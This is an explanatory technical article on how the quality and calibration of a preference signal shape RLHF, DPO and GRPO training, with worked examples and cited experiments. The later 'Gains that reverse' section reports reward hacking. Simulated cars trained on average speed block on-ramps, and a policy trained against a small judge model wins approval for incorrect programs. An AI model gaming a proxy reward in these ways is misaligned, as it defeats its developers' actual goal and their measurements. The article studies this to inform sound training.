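# How the quality and calibration of a preference signal decide whether preference-based learning works

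## From a score to a trained policy

Preference-based learning trains a language model on comparisons. A person or a program picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more probable and answers like the rejected one less probable. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise side by side, such as helpfulness, clarity or tone. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

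The *goal* is what the developers want to improve. Nobody can measure it directly from an answer, so the winners and losers come from a *scoring function*, or score, which is whatever ranks answers in practice. The model learns about the goal only through the score.

A dataset can therefore contain a hundred thousand comparisons with clear winners and still not improve the model. Suppose a team wants more helpful answers but ranks them by word count. Every pair has a clear winner, the gaps run to hundreds of words, and new pairs are easy to produce. The model will learn to write longer answers, but it will become more helpful only by chance. If the team adds similar criteria, such as the number of headings and the number of examples, the dataset becomes *expressive*, meaning it has many pairs, varied answers, several criteria and wide score gaps, whether or not any of these reflect the goal.

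### One prompt through the pipeline

A small example in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) illustrates the whole process. A customer writes that an order is several days late and asks for its status.

Preference training first needs answers to compare. The model in training is the *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For a language model, this is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the ones before (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, sample both answers from the reference policy, but note that in practice one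 would like to reuse public datasets, whose answers may come from elsewhere. *DCRM* (2025) sorts preference datasets by where the answers come from and what labels them.

The next step is to score the answers, and several kinds of score are in use. The original kind is human votes, where annotators pick one of two answers or rate each on a scale. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the most common practice is then to keep only the direction of the preference and discard its strength. Because votes cost money, teams fit a *reward model* to them, which is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. It can then score any number of new answers. A *judge model* is an ordinary language model with instructions for comparing answers, so it doesn't need to be fitted to votes. The prompt from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, lists helpfulness,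 relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, and length and order of presentation as factors to disregard. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO now get their labels from a strong model in a similar way. Automatic metrics, such as the number of tests a program passes or the overlap between a summary and a reference summary, involve no opinion. A rubric is a list of criteria for a prompt. A judge model checks the criteria one at a time, and a formula combines the results into a single number, called a composite score.

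In Xiao and Zhu's example, a customer asks where their parcel is, and a judge model compares two replies. The judge's instructions define a good reply as one that is courteous, clear and concise and addresses the customer's concern. One reply apologises warmly and promises to sort things out quickly. The other begins "Hey, stuff happens!" The judge picks the apology, as nearly anyone would, though it doesn't mention where the parcel is. The choice is correct and the gap between the replies is wide, but a model could train on thousands of such comparisons without getting better at telling customers where their parcels are.

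The scored answers then go into *preference pairs*, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. One prompt with $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives up to 36 pairs. Lambert notes that such pairs are highly correlated, so a count of pairs overstates how much independent judgement a dataset contains. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares the standard method, in which several models answer and a judge ranks them, with a cheaper one that uses model size in place of a score. In the cheaper method, a large and a small model from the same family each answer, and the large model's answer is always the chosen one. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used this method with Qwen 3 models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

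The last step is to update the policy. In RLHF, the policy writes new answers during training, the reward model scores each one, and the update depends on the size of the score. In DPO, the score is no longer used once the pairs exist. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) states as a proposition that, with the candidate answers, the policy, the reference policy and the training settings fixed, a scoring rule affects the DPO loss and its gradient only through the collection of pairs it produces.

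### The Bradley–Terry model

Both methods need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players. It puts the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

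Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of beating the other. With a lead of 1, the higher-scoring answer's chance is 73%, with a lead of 2 it is 88%, and with a lead of 3 it is 95%.

Only the difference between two answers' scores matters, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing. Rafailov and colleagues show that two scoring functions lead to the same preferences and the same trained policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt and not on the answer. The scale of the scores does matter, since doubling them all turns a 73% preference into an 88% one.

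To fit a reward model, one finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable under the formula. For a pair with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$. Disagreement among annotators keeps the best-fitting gap between the two scores finite. If 73 of 100 people choose the same answer, its best-fitting score is about 1 higher than the other answer's.

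All this assumes that people's choices have the Bradley–Terry form, which they may not. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze what happens when they don't in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. Bradley–Terry requires score differences to add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. If the true figure for A against C is also 73%, no set of scores can reproduce all three percentages, even though the order of the answers is clear. A bigger model does not help, because it still gives each answer a single score.

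### The policy that both methods aim for

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average score, minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and over the policy's own answers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers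 similar to those in its training data, and a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines. Move the penalty inside the average and divide by $-\beta$, and the task is now to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Define a new policy

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

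where $Z(x)$ is there to make the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise then equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Nothing in $Z(x)$ depends on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best policy takes each answer's old probability, multiplies it by the exponential of its score over $\beta$, and rescales.

So an answer gains probability only if its score exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends on how well the likely alternatives score. The table shows this calculation for four replies to the customer with the late parcel, using invented numbers and $\beta = 1$.

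| Reply | Reference policy | Score, apology first | Target policy | Score, status first | Target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the parcel's status and a new date | 10% | 2 | 8% | 3 | 34% |
| Apologises, no information | 40% | 3 | 82% | 2 | 49% |
| Asks for the order number | 30% | 1 | 8% | 1 | 14% |
| "Stuff happens" | 20% | 0 | 2% | 0 | 3% |

Suppose the goal ranks the replies in the order of the rows. The score that puts the apology first gets five of the six possible pairs right, but the useful reply still becomes rarer. Its score is above the average under the reference policy, 1.7, but below 2.3, the threshold for becoming more common. If the top two scores are swapped, the useful reply's probability more than triples. The apology is still the most likely reply because it started out four times as common. Wills and colleagues likewise point out that a policy trained with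 DPO can shift every pair in the right direction, relative to the reference policy, and still give the worse answer more often.

With the reference policy and $\beta$ fixed, the score alone determines which answers become more likely. Whether this improves the policy depends on whether the higher-scoring answers it gives also tend to meet the goal better. If every answer to a prompt has the same score, the exponentials cancel and $\pi^*$ equals the reference policy for that prompt.

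DPO gets to the same formula from the other end. Write $\rho_\pi(y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which a policy $\pi$ has changed an answer's old probability. Solving the formula for the score then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(Z(x)\,\rho_{\pi^*}(y)\big).$$

Put this into the Bradley–Terry model and $Z(x)$ cancels, since it is the same for both answers. What remains is a preference probability with nothing but policies in it, and the DPO loss for one pair is its negative logarithm:

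$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_c) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_r)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters of the model being trained, and $\rho_\theta$ is that model's ratio to the reference policy. Training minimises the average of this loss over all preference pairs. Each of the two terms inside $\sigma$ measures how far the policy has raised an answer above its reference probability, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. A gradient step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy and all implicit rewards are zero, so every pair carries the same weight, whether the score gap behind it was 0.1 or 3.

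The two methods agree only if the labels occur at Bradley–Terry frequencies, so that an answer with a slightly higher score still loses many of its comparisons. With enough data and a flexible enough model, DPO then arrives at $\pi^*$ for the given score. Many pipelines instead always label the higher-scoring answer as chosen. A lemma in Wills and colleagues implies that the ideal gap between the two answers' implicit rewards is then infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The policy still learns from the score which answer is better, but not by how much.

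### Describing a preference signal

The *preference signal* is the information that reaches the training loss about which answers are better and by how much. Its simplest measurable property is the *margin*, the difference in score between the chosen and the rejected answer. In the apology-first column of the table, the apology beats "stuff happens" by a margin of 3.

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of answer pairs that the score puts in the same order as the goal does, five in six for that column. Since the goal can't be measured directly, experiments substitute a trusted measure, often called the ground-truth reward. Ranking accuracy also depends on which pairs one checks. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmarks usually test reward models on a fixed set of answers, while RLHF applies them only to *on-policy* answers, those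 written by the current policy. Accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading if the two sets of answers differ much.

*Calibration* is agreement between the preference probability that a score implies and how often the preferred answer wins. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines it for rankings of any length, with Bradley–Terry as the two-item case. For pairs, the favoured answer should win 70% of all comparisons to which the score assigns 70%. This applies to the pool of comparisons as a whole, so a calibrated score may assign 70% to every pair even if the true probability is 60% for half of them and 80% for the other half. The definition also depends on what counts as winning, for which *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses the share of annotators who vote for an answer. A score in arbitrary units, such as a word count, implies no probability until someone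 fits a scale to it. *WildReward* (2026) does this for its reward models by passing the margin through a logistic function with a fitted slope and offset.

*Reward variance* is how widely the scores spread over the answers that the current policy is likely to give. Razin and colleagues define it as the variance of $r(x,y)$ with $y$ drawn from the policy, which equals half the average squared margin between two independent draws. It depends on both the score and the policy. With the apology-first scores, it is 1.4 under the reference policy but only 0.5 under the target policy, because the target policy gives the same reply most of the time.

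None of these properties implies another. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the margin depends on the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair. Reward variance depends on how much scores differ among the policy's own answers, and calibration on whether score differences match how often people agree. If each pair contains one answer from a very large model and one from a very small model, margins can be wide even when the policy's own answers all score about the same. Word count, used as a score, has wide margins and high reward variance, but it may rank answers by helpfulness no better than chance.

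## Whether the score points toward the goal

Training on a score improves the policy only if answers that score higher also tend to serve the goal better. A short calculation makes this condition exact.

### The covariance rule

Fix a prompt, and write $s(y)$ for the score of answer $y$, $g(y)$ for its value by the goal, and $\eta$ for $1/\beta$. The policy that RLHF and DPO both aim for is then

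$$\pi_\eta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\eta s(y)}}{Z(\eta)}.$$

At $\eta = 0$ this is the reference policy. A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty for leaving the reference policy, so the score has more effect. To see how an answer's probability changes with $\eta$, take the logarithm, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \eta s(y) - \log Z(\eta)$, and differentiate. The derivative of $\log Z(\eta)$ is the average score under the current policy, $\mathbb{E}_\eta[s]$, so

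$$\frac{d\pi_\eta(y)}{d\eta} = \pi_\eta(y)\,\big(s(y) - \mathbb{E}_\eta[s]\big).$$

An answer gains probability as long as its score beats the current average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It is the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, in which types fitter than the average spread. Multiplying both sides by $g(y)$ and adding up over all answers gives the change in the average goal value:

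$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[g] = \mathbb{E}_\eta[g s] - \mathbb{E}_\eta[g]\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(g, s).$$

The covariance is positive if answers with above-average scores tend to have above-average goal values, and negative if they tend to have below-average ones. Each answer is weighted by how often the current policy gives it, so the sign can differ between policies even when the score and the goal are the same.

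The rule describes only the average goal value. Suppose the four replies to the customer with the late parcel have goal values of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The score that ranks the apology first has a covariance of 0.92 with the goal under the reference policy, and at $\beta = 1$ the average goal value rises from 1.4 to 1.95. The average rises because apologies replace worse replies, even though the reply that gives the parcel's status becomes rarer.

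A covariance is the product of a correlation and two standard deviations, so the rate of improvement is $\rho\,\sigma_g\,\sigma_s$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between goal and score. Only $\rho$ can be negative. The spread of the scores, $\sigma_s$, affects how fast the policy moves, and it matters a good deal for how long training takes. But it doesn't affect how much a given amount of movement is worth. For small $\eta$, the KL divergence $D$ from the reference policy is about $\eta^2\sigma_s^2/2$, and substituting this into the gain $\eta\rho\sigma_g\sigma_s$ leaves

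$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[g] - \mathbb{E}_0[g] \approx \rho\,\sigma_g\sqrt{2D}.$$

Doubling every score doubles the rate at which the policy improves as $\eta$ increases, but the policy also reaches any given divergence at half the $\eta$, so the gain at that divergence is the same.

### Two scores for the same four answers

Suppose the reference policy gives four answers equally often. The table compares two scores for them at $\eta = 0.5$.

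| Answer | Goal | Score $S_1$ | Policy under $S_1$ | Score $S_2$ | Policy under $S_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 38.7% | 5 | 6.1% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 23.5% | 7 | 16.5% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 23.5% | 10 | 73.8% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 14.3% | 4 | 3.7% |

$S_1$ tracks the goal better than $S_2$. Its covariance with the goal is 0.75, compared with exactly 0 for $S_2$. $S_1$ separates five of the six pairs and orders all five correctly, while $S_2$ separates all six but gets three wrong (B over A, C over A and C over B). Without the goal column, $S_2$ would look like the better score because it separates more pairs, with margins of up to 6 and a variance of 5.25, while $S_1$ has margins of at most 2 and a variance of 0.5.

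At $\eta = 0.5$, the average goal value rises from 1.5 to about 1.87 under $S_1$ and falls to about 1.25 under $S_2$. The policy trained on $S_2$ also moves much further from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 0.57, compared with 0.06 for the policy trained on $S_1$.

$S_2$ does harm because its covariance is zero only at the start. As the policy gives C more often and A and B less often, the covariance falls, reaching about −0.63 by $\eta = 0.5$. In the limit of very large $\eta$, the policy always gives A (worth 3) under $S_1$ and C (worth 1) under $S_2$.

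DPO uses only which answer wins each pair, not the margin, so $S_2$ affects it a little differently. Suppose it trains on all the pairs that a score separates, and the policy can change each answer's probability freely. The first update then shifts each answer's log-probability, up to a shared constant, in proportion to its wins minus its losses. These differences are −1, +1, +3 and −3 for $S_2$, which have a covariance of 0.5 with the goal, and +3, 0, 0 and −3 for $S_1$, which have a covariance of 2.25. Because DPO ignores how far ahead C is, the first step on $S_2$ helps slightly. With enough training, the policy still ends up at C, which wins all its comparisons.

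### Pass/fail scores that make mistakes

For code and mathematics, the score often comes from a verifier, which passes or fails each answer, for instance by running tests on a program. Verifiers pass some wrong answers (false positives) and fail some correct ones (false negatives). Rad and colleagues ask whether such mistakes only slow training or can also reverse it.

Their answer depends on a single number, known in statistics as Youden's index:

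$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that pass, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that pass. Let $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer. If the goal is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the covariance between goal and score is $p(1-p)J$, which has the same sign as $J$ for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

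Rad and colleagues study GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. It then raises the probability of answers with a positive result and lowers that of the others. Averaged over the randomness of sampling, the probability of a wrong answer follows

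$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\alpha\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the pass/fail scores. The factor $p(1-p)$ appears twice because an update changes the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to $p(1-p)$, and converting log-odds into a probability brings in the same factor again.

In this equation, wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive, though more slowly when the signal is weaker. If $J$ is zero, nothing changes on average, and if $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't change the direction. Even with a positive $J$, the policy must sometimes answer correctly to improve, because at $p = 1$ the right-hand side is zero and training has no correct answers to amplify.

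To check the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs, and flipped the test verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each, without a KL penalty. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | Wrong answers that pass | Correct answers that fail | Solved after training |
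|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the equation in every row. The two rows with $J = 0.3$ also differ as expected. When most answers are wrong, a verifier that passes almost nothing has a smaller $\sigma(p)$ than one that passes most answers, so the same $J$ produces faster learning with the stricter verifier.

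Accuracy collapsed more at $J = -0.1$ than the equation predicts. Wrong answers should start to spread several times more slowly there than correct answers do at $J = 0.3$, yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points in the same number of steps that brought gains of 2 or 3. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be partly because a worsening model writes longer answers that exceed the length limit. The training software scores these as failures, which would lower the effective $J$ further. The equation also implies that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training as long as $J$ is positive, but these runs are too short to confirm that.

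### When J is zero and the model still learns

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a wider range of error rates on a larger model, Qwen3 8B. They used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. The untrained model scored 0.487 on 90 validation problems. Training with correct test results raised its score to a peak of 0.900.

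One of their experiments tested 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, with each rate set to 5%, 15%, 30%, 40% or 50%. $J$ is positive in 24 of them, and the model learned in every one, with peaks between 0.823 and 0.906. In the remaining combination both rates are 50%, so $J$ is zero and the model should have neither improved nor worsened, and it peaked at 0.781.

This happened because the tests were only part of the score. An answer without a properly marked block of code got −0.25, and the experiment did not corrupt this penalty. Early in training, many answers ran out of space before they got to the code. So even with worthless test results, the score still favoured answers that contained a program over those without one, which can't pass any tests. The whole score therefore had a positive covariance with the goal, although $J$ for the tests alone was zero. Plesner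 and colleagues note that they can't separate better formatting from better programming using their records, so it is unclear how much programming the model learned in that run.

How errors are distributed within a group also matters. In the grid, two independent random draws per group decided the errors. With both rates at 50%, the draws gave every program in the group the same test result half the time, which left only the formatting penalty to learn from. In a separate experiment, a single draw decided whether to invert all of a group's results. At 50%, $J$ is again zero, but the four runs peaked at 0.599 on average and fell to an average of 0.355 late in training, below the untrained model. Results varied widely between runs. The distribution of errors also made a difference when only 10% of results were wrong: inverting whole groups gave a peak of 0.891, while flipping single test results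 gave 0.854. When whole groups are inverted, each group's answers are ranked either in the correct order or in reverse, and the correct orders outnumber the reversed ones nine to one. Flipping single results scrambles the order within nearly every group. The comparison at 10% rests on only six runs for one method and two for the other.

### Errors that repeat

Errors from random flips average out over many updates, because a wrong program that passes by luck will probably fail the next time it is scored. Errors from real test suites tend to repeat. If a suite never tests an empty list, a program that crashes on empty lists passes every time.

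Such persistent errors limit how good the policy can get, as well as how quickly it improves. All passing answers have the same score, so under the covariance rule their probabilities rise by the same factor. With strong enough training, the policy gives only passing answers, in their original proportions. Suppose the reference policy writes a correct program 30% of the time, a wrong one that passes 20% of the time and a wrong one that fails 50% of the time, and that all correct programs pass. Then $J$ starts at $1 - 20/70$, or about 0.71. The policy improves until 60% of its programs are correct. Learning stops there because every wrong program it still writes passes, which brings $J$ to zero. If the errors were random and $J$ were also 0.71, the policy would reach 100% correct.

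Rad and colleagues show that GRPO without a KL penalty concentrates on the most common of several equally rewarded answers. If that answer is a wrong program that passes the tests, it would displace the correct programs.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested how much harm persistent errors do in practice. Two sets of training runs used the same 250 MBPP tasks, starting model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B) and random seeds, and differed only in the tests that determined the reward. One set used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used an extended suite with about 105 per task. The extended suite was also used to score both sets of runs on 292 held-out tasks.

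The original tests rewarded many programs that should have failed. On the 77 tasks that an audit before training had marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extended suite, against 2.1% on the other tasks. Average training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extended suite. But models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out tasks than models trained on the extended suite. The upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had fixed in advance.

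Part of the reason is that the extended suite has errors of its own. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed it and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. The other part is that a correct program and a wrong one earn the same reward when both pass, so training favours them equally over programs that fail. All the encouragement went to wrong code only in groups where every passing program was wrong, which were about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended suite didn't grow during the 400 steps, and samples from the untrained model already contained the same kinds of mistake. The share didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other model families either.

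This is good evidence that an ordinary leaky test suite keeps $J$ well above zero, but weaker evidence that leaks are harmless. Training raised held-out scores by only about two points in total, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain. The models were also small and the runs short. Zhang cites experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026) that used artificial false positives in arithmetic tasks, systematic rather than random. The outcomes ranged from a plateau below the best possible result to complete collapse.

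### Alignment and amplification

A simpler way to get a policy that gives only passing answers, in their original proportions, is to sample many answers, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this success conditioning and works out exactly how much it improves a policy.

Let $Q(y)$ be the probability that answer $y$ succeeds. By Bayes' rule, the new policy gives $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,Q(y)/\bar{Q}$, where $\bar{Q}$ is the average success rate. The success rate therefore rises by $\mathrm{Var}(Q)/\bar{Q}$, which can't be negative but can be tiny. In an example of Russo's, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time, another succeeds 50.5% of the time, and the initial policy chooses each half the time. Success conditioning changes those shares to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises the success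 rate from 50% to 50.005%.

Now suppose that a proxy decides what counts as a success, and that answer $y$ passes it with probability $\tilde{Q}(y)$. The true success rate then changes by $\mathrm{Cov}(Q, \tilde{Q})$ divided by the average of $\tilde{Q}$. This is the covariance rule again, except that it now holds exactly for a whole step of training and not only for a very small one. Dividing by the improvement that the true criterion would have produced gives Russo's result:

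$$\frac{\text{improvement with the proxy}}{\text{improvement with the true criterion}} = \underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{CV}(\tilde{Q})}{\mathrm{CV}(Q)}}_{\text{amplification}} \times \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}(Q, \tilde{Q})}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Amplification measures how much more sharply the proxy separates answers than the true criterion does. Alignment measures whether the proxy separates them in the right direction.

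In the example with two nearly equal options, suppose a proxy passes the worse one 10% of the time and the better one 90% of the time. Alignment is 1 and amplification is 80, so the gain is 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.005. A proxy can therefore be a better training signal than the goal. If the pass rates are swapped, amplification is still 80 but alignment is −1, so the same wide score gap produces a loss of 0.4 points.

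Developers often make this trade without noticing when they set a threshold for which answers to keep. Russo illustrates it with 100 options, chosen equally often at first, each of which gives a random reward between 0 and 1. One is reliably good, with rewards close to 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but are erratic, with many rewards near 0 and many near 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the good option passes 92% of the time and a typical erratic one about 30%, so the good option's share roughly triples, from 1% to 3%. Keeping each choice with a probability equal to its reward would raise that share to only 1.8%. But with a threshold of 0.99, the good option passes 1.5% of the time and a typical erratic one about 6%. The filter then favors erratic options that got lucky, and the average reward falls below where it started. Stricter filtering helps up to a point and then does harm, even though the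 threshold always applies to the true reward.

### Gains that reverse

Success conditioning is a single step from a fixed policy. Over a longer run, the policy's answers change, and so does the covariance. For example, raising the score of answer A in $S_2$ from 5 to 7 gives a new score, $S_3$, with values 7, 7, 10 and 4 for answers A to D. Its covariance with the goal starts at 0.75, the same as for $S_1$, and the average goal value at first climbs from 1.5 to a peak of 1.56 at $\eta = 0.17$. It then falls back to 1.5 by $\eta = 0.37$ and to 1.41 at $\eta = 0.5$, and continues to fall toward 1. Early on, $S_3$ mainly reduces the probability of D, which helps because D is the worst answer by both the score and the goal. As D becomes rarer, the choice between C and the two better answers matters more, and $S_3$ wrongly ranks C above both.

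*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a score a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the reference policy in RLHF. It defines reward hacking as optimising a policy for the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy did. One of its examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is short journey times, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. But when the self-driving cars are trained to maximise average speed, they learn to block the motorway's on-ramps. Average speed rises because traffic on the motorway moves freely, but the cars on the ramps never arrive. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data on their driving would not have revealed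 the problem.

The same thing happened in all five test environments. One was RLHF with a large reward model as the goal and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. Training with the usual KL penalty, tuned to the best strength, instead raised the true reward from the base policy's level to 16.81, and a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence raised it to 16.94.

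Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound that suggests why the second penalty might work better. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure the gains in both rewards in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, $\chi^2$ is the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ over the new policy's answers, minus 1. It grows very quickly when the new policy often gives answers that the base policy rarely gives, and the original correlation is least informative on these answers. The bound guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds $0.44\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with a correlation of 0.9, or $0.87\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with a correlation of 0.5. The bound is a worst case, so the policy may still have improved if the proxy gain is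 below this threshold.

Judge models can produce the same reversal. In another experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the ratings kept rising while the true score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score reached 0.871 and stayed there. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one's approvals were less often correct. Each judge was tested in only one run, and the runs don't establish how the policy came to earn approval for incorrect programs.

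How far can a policy go before its gains reverse? Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023, again with a large reward model as the goal. They found that the true reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, as the covariance rule predicts for small divergences, and later declines. Researchers reported a similar rise and fall for direct methods such as DPO in 2024. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data to this picture. In a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ can't exceed

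$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2qM)\}},$$

where $q$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can't raise this ceiling, and an imperfect score can then lead the policy downhill. The safe distance therefore grows with the amount of data, but only logarithmically.

The experiments treated the scores of a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt and kept the one that the small model scored highest. The best true reward that each small model could achieve closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest model. Plain $\log M$ fits almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form is uncertain,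 but a linear relationship fits far worse, at 0.571. By the $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the best true reward by only about 40%.

Even this slow growth depends on where the labels come from. Aouad and colleagues took all their labels from the goal itself, some with random noise, so each comparison added information about the goal. When the labels come from a score like $S_2$, more pairs only train the model to reproduce $S_2$ more accurately.

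## Calibration and label noise

A score can rank two answers correctly and still give a badly wrong estimate of how often people prefer the better one. Training uses preference probabilities to update the policy, so these errors affect how far the policy moves and on which answers.

### What DPO does with a wrong probability

Suppose a share $p$ of the labels for a pair favour answer $y_1$ and the rest favour $y_2$. Let $h = \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_1) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_2)$ be the gap between their implicit rewards. The average DPO loss for the pair is

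$$-p\log\sigma(h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-h).$$

Its derivative with respect to $h$ is $\sigma(h) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(h) = p$. Solving for the policy gives

$$\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_1)}{\rho_\theta(y_2)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

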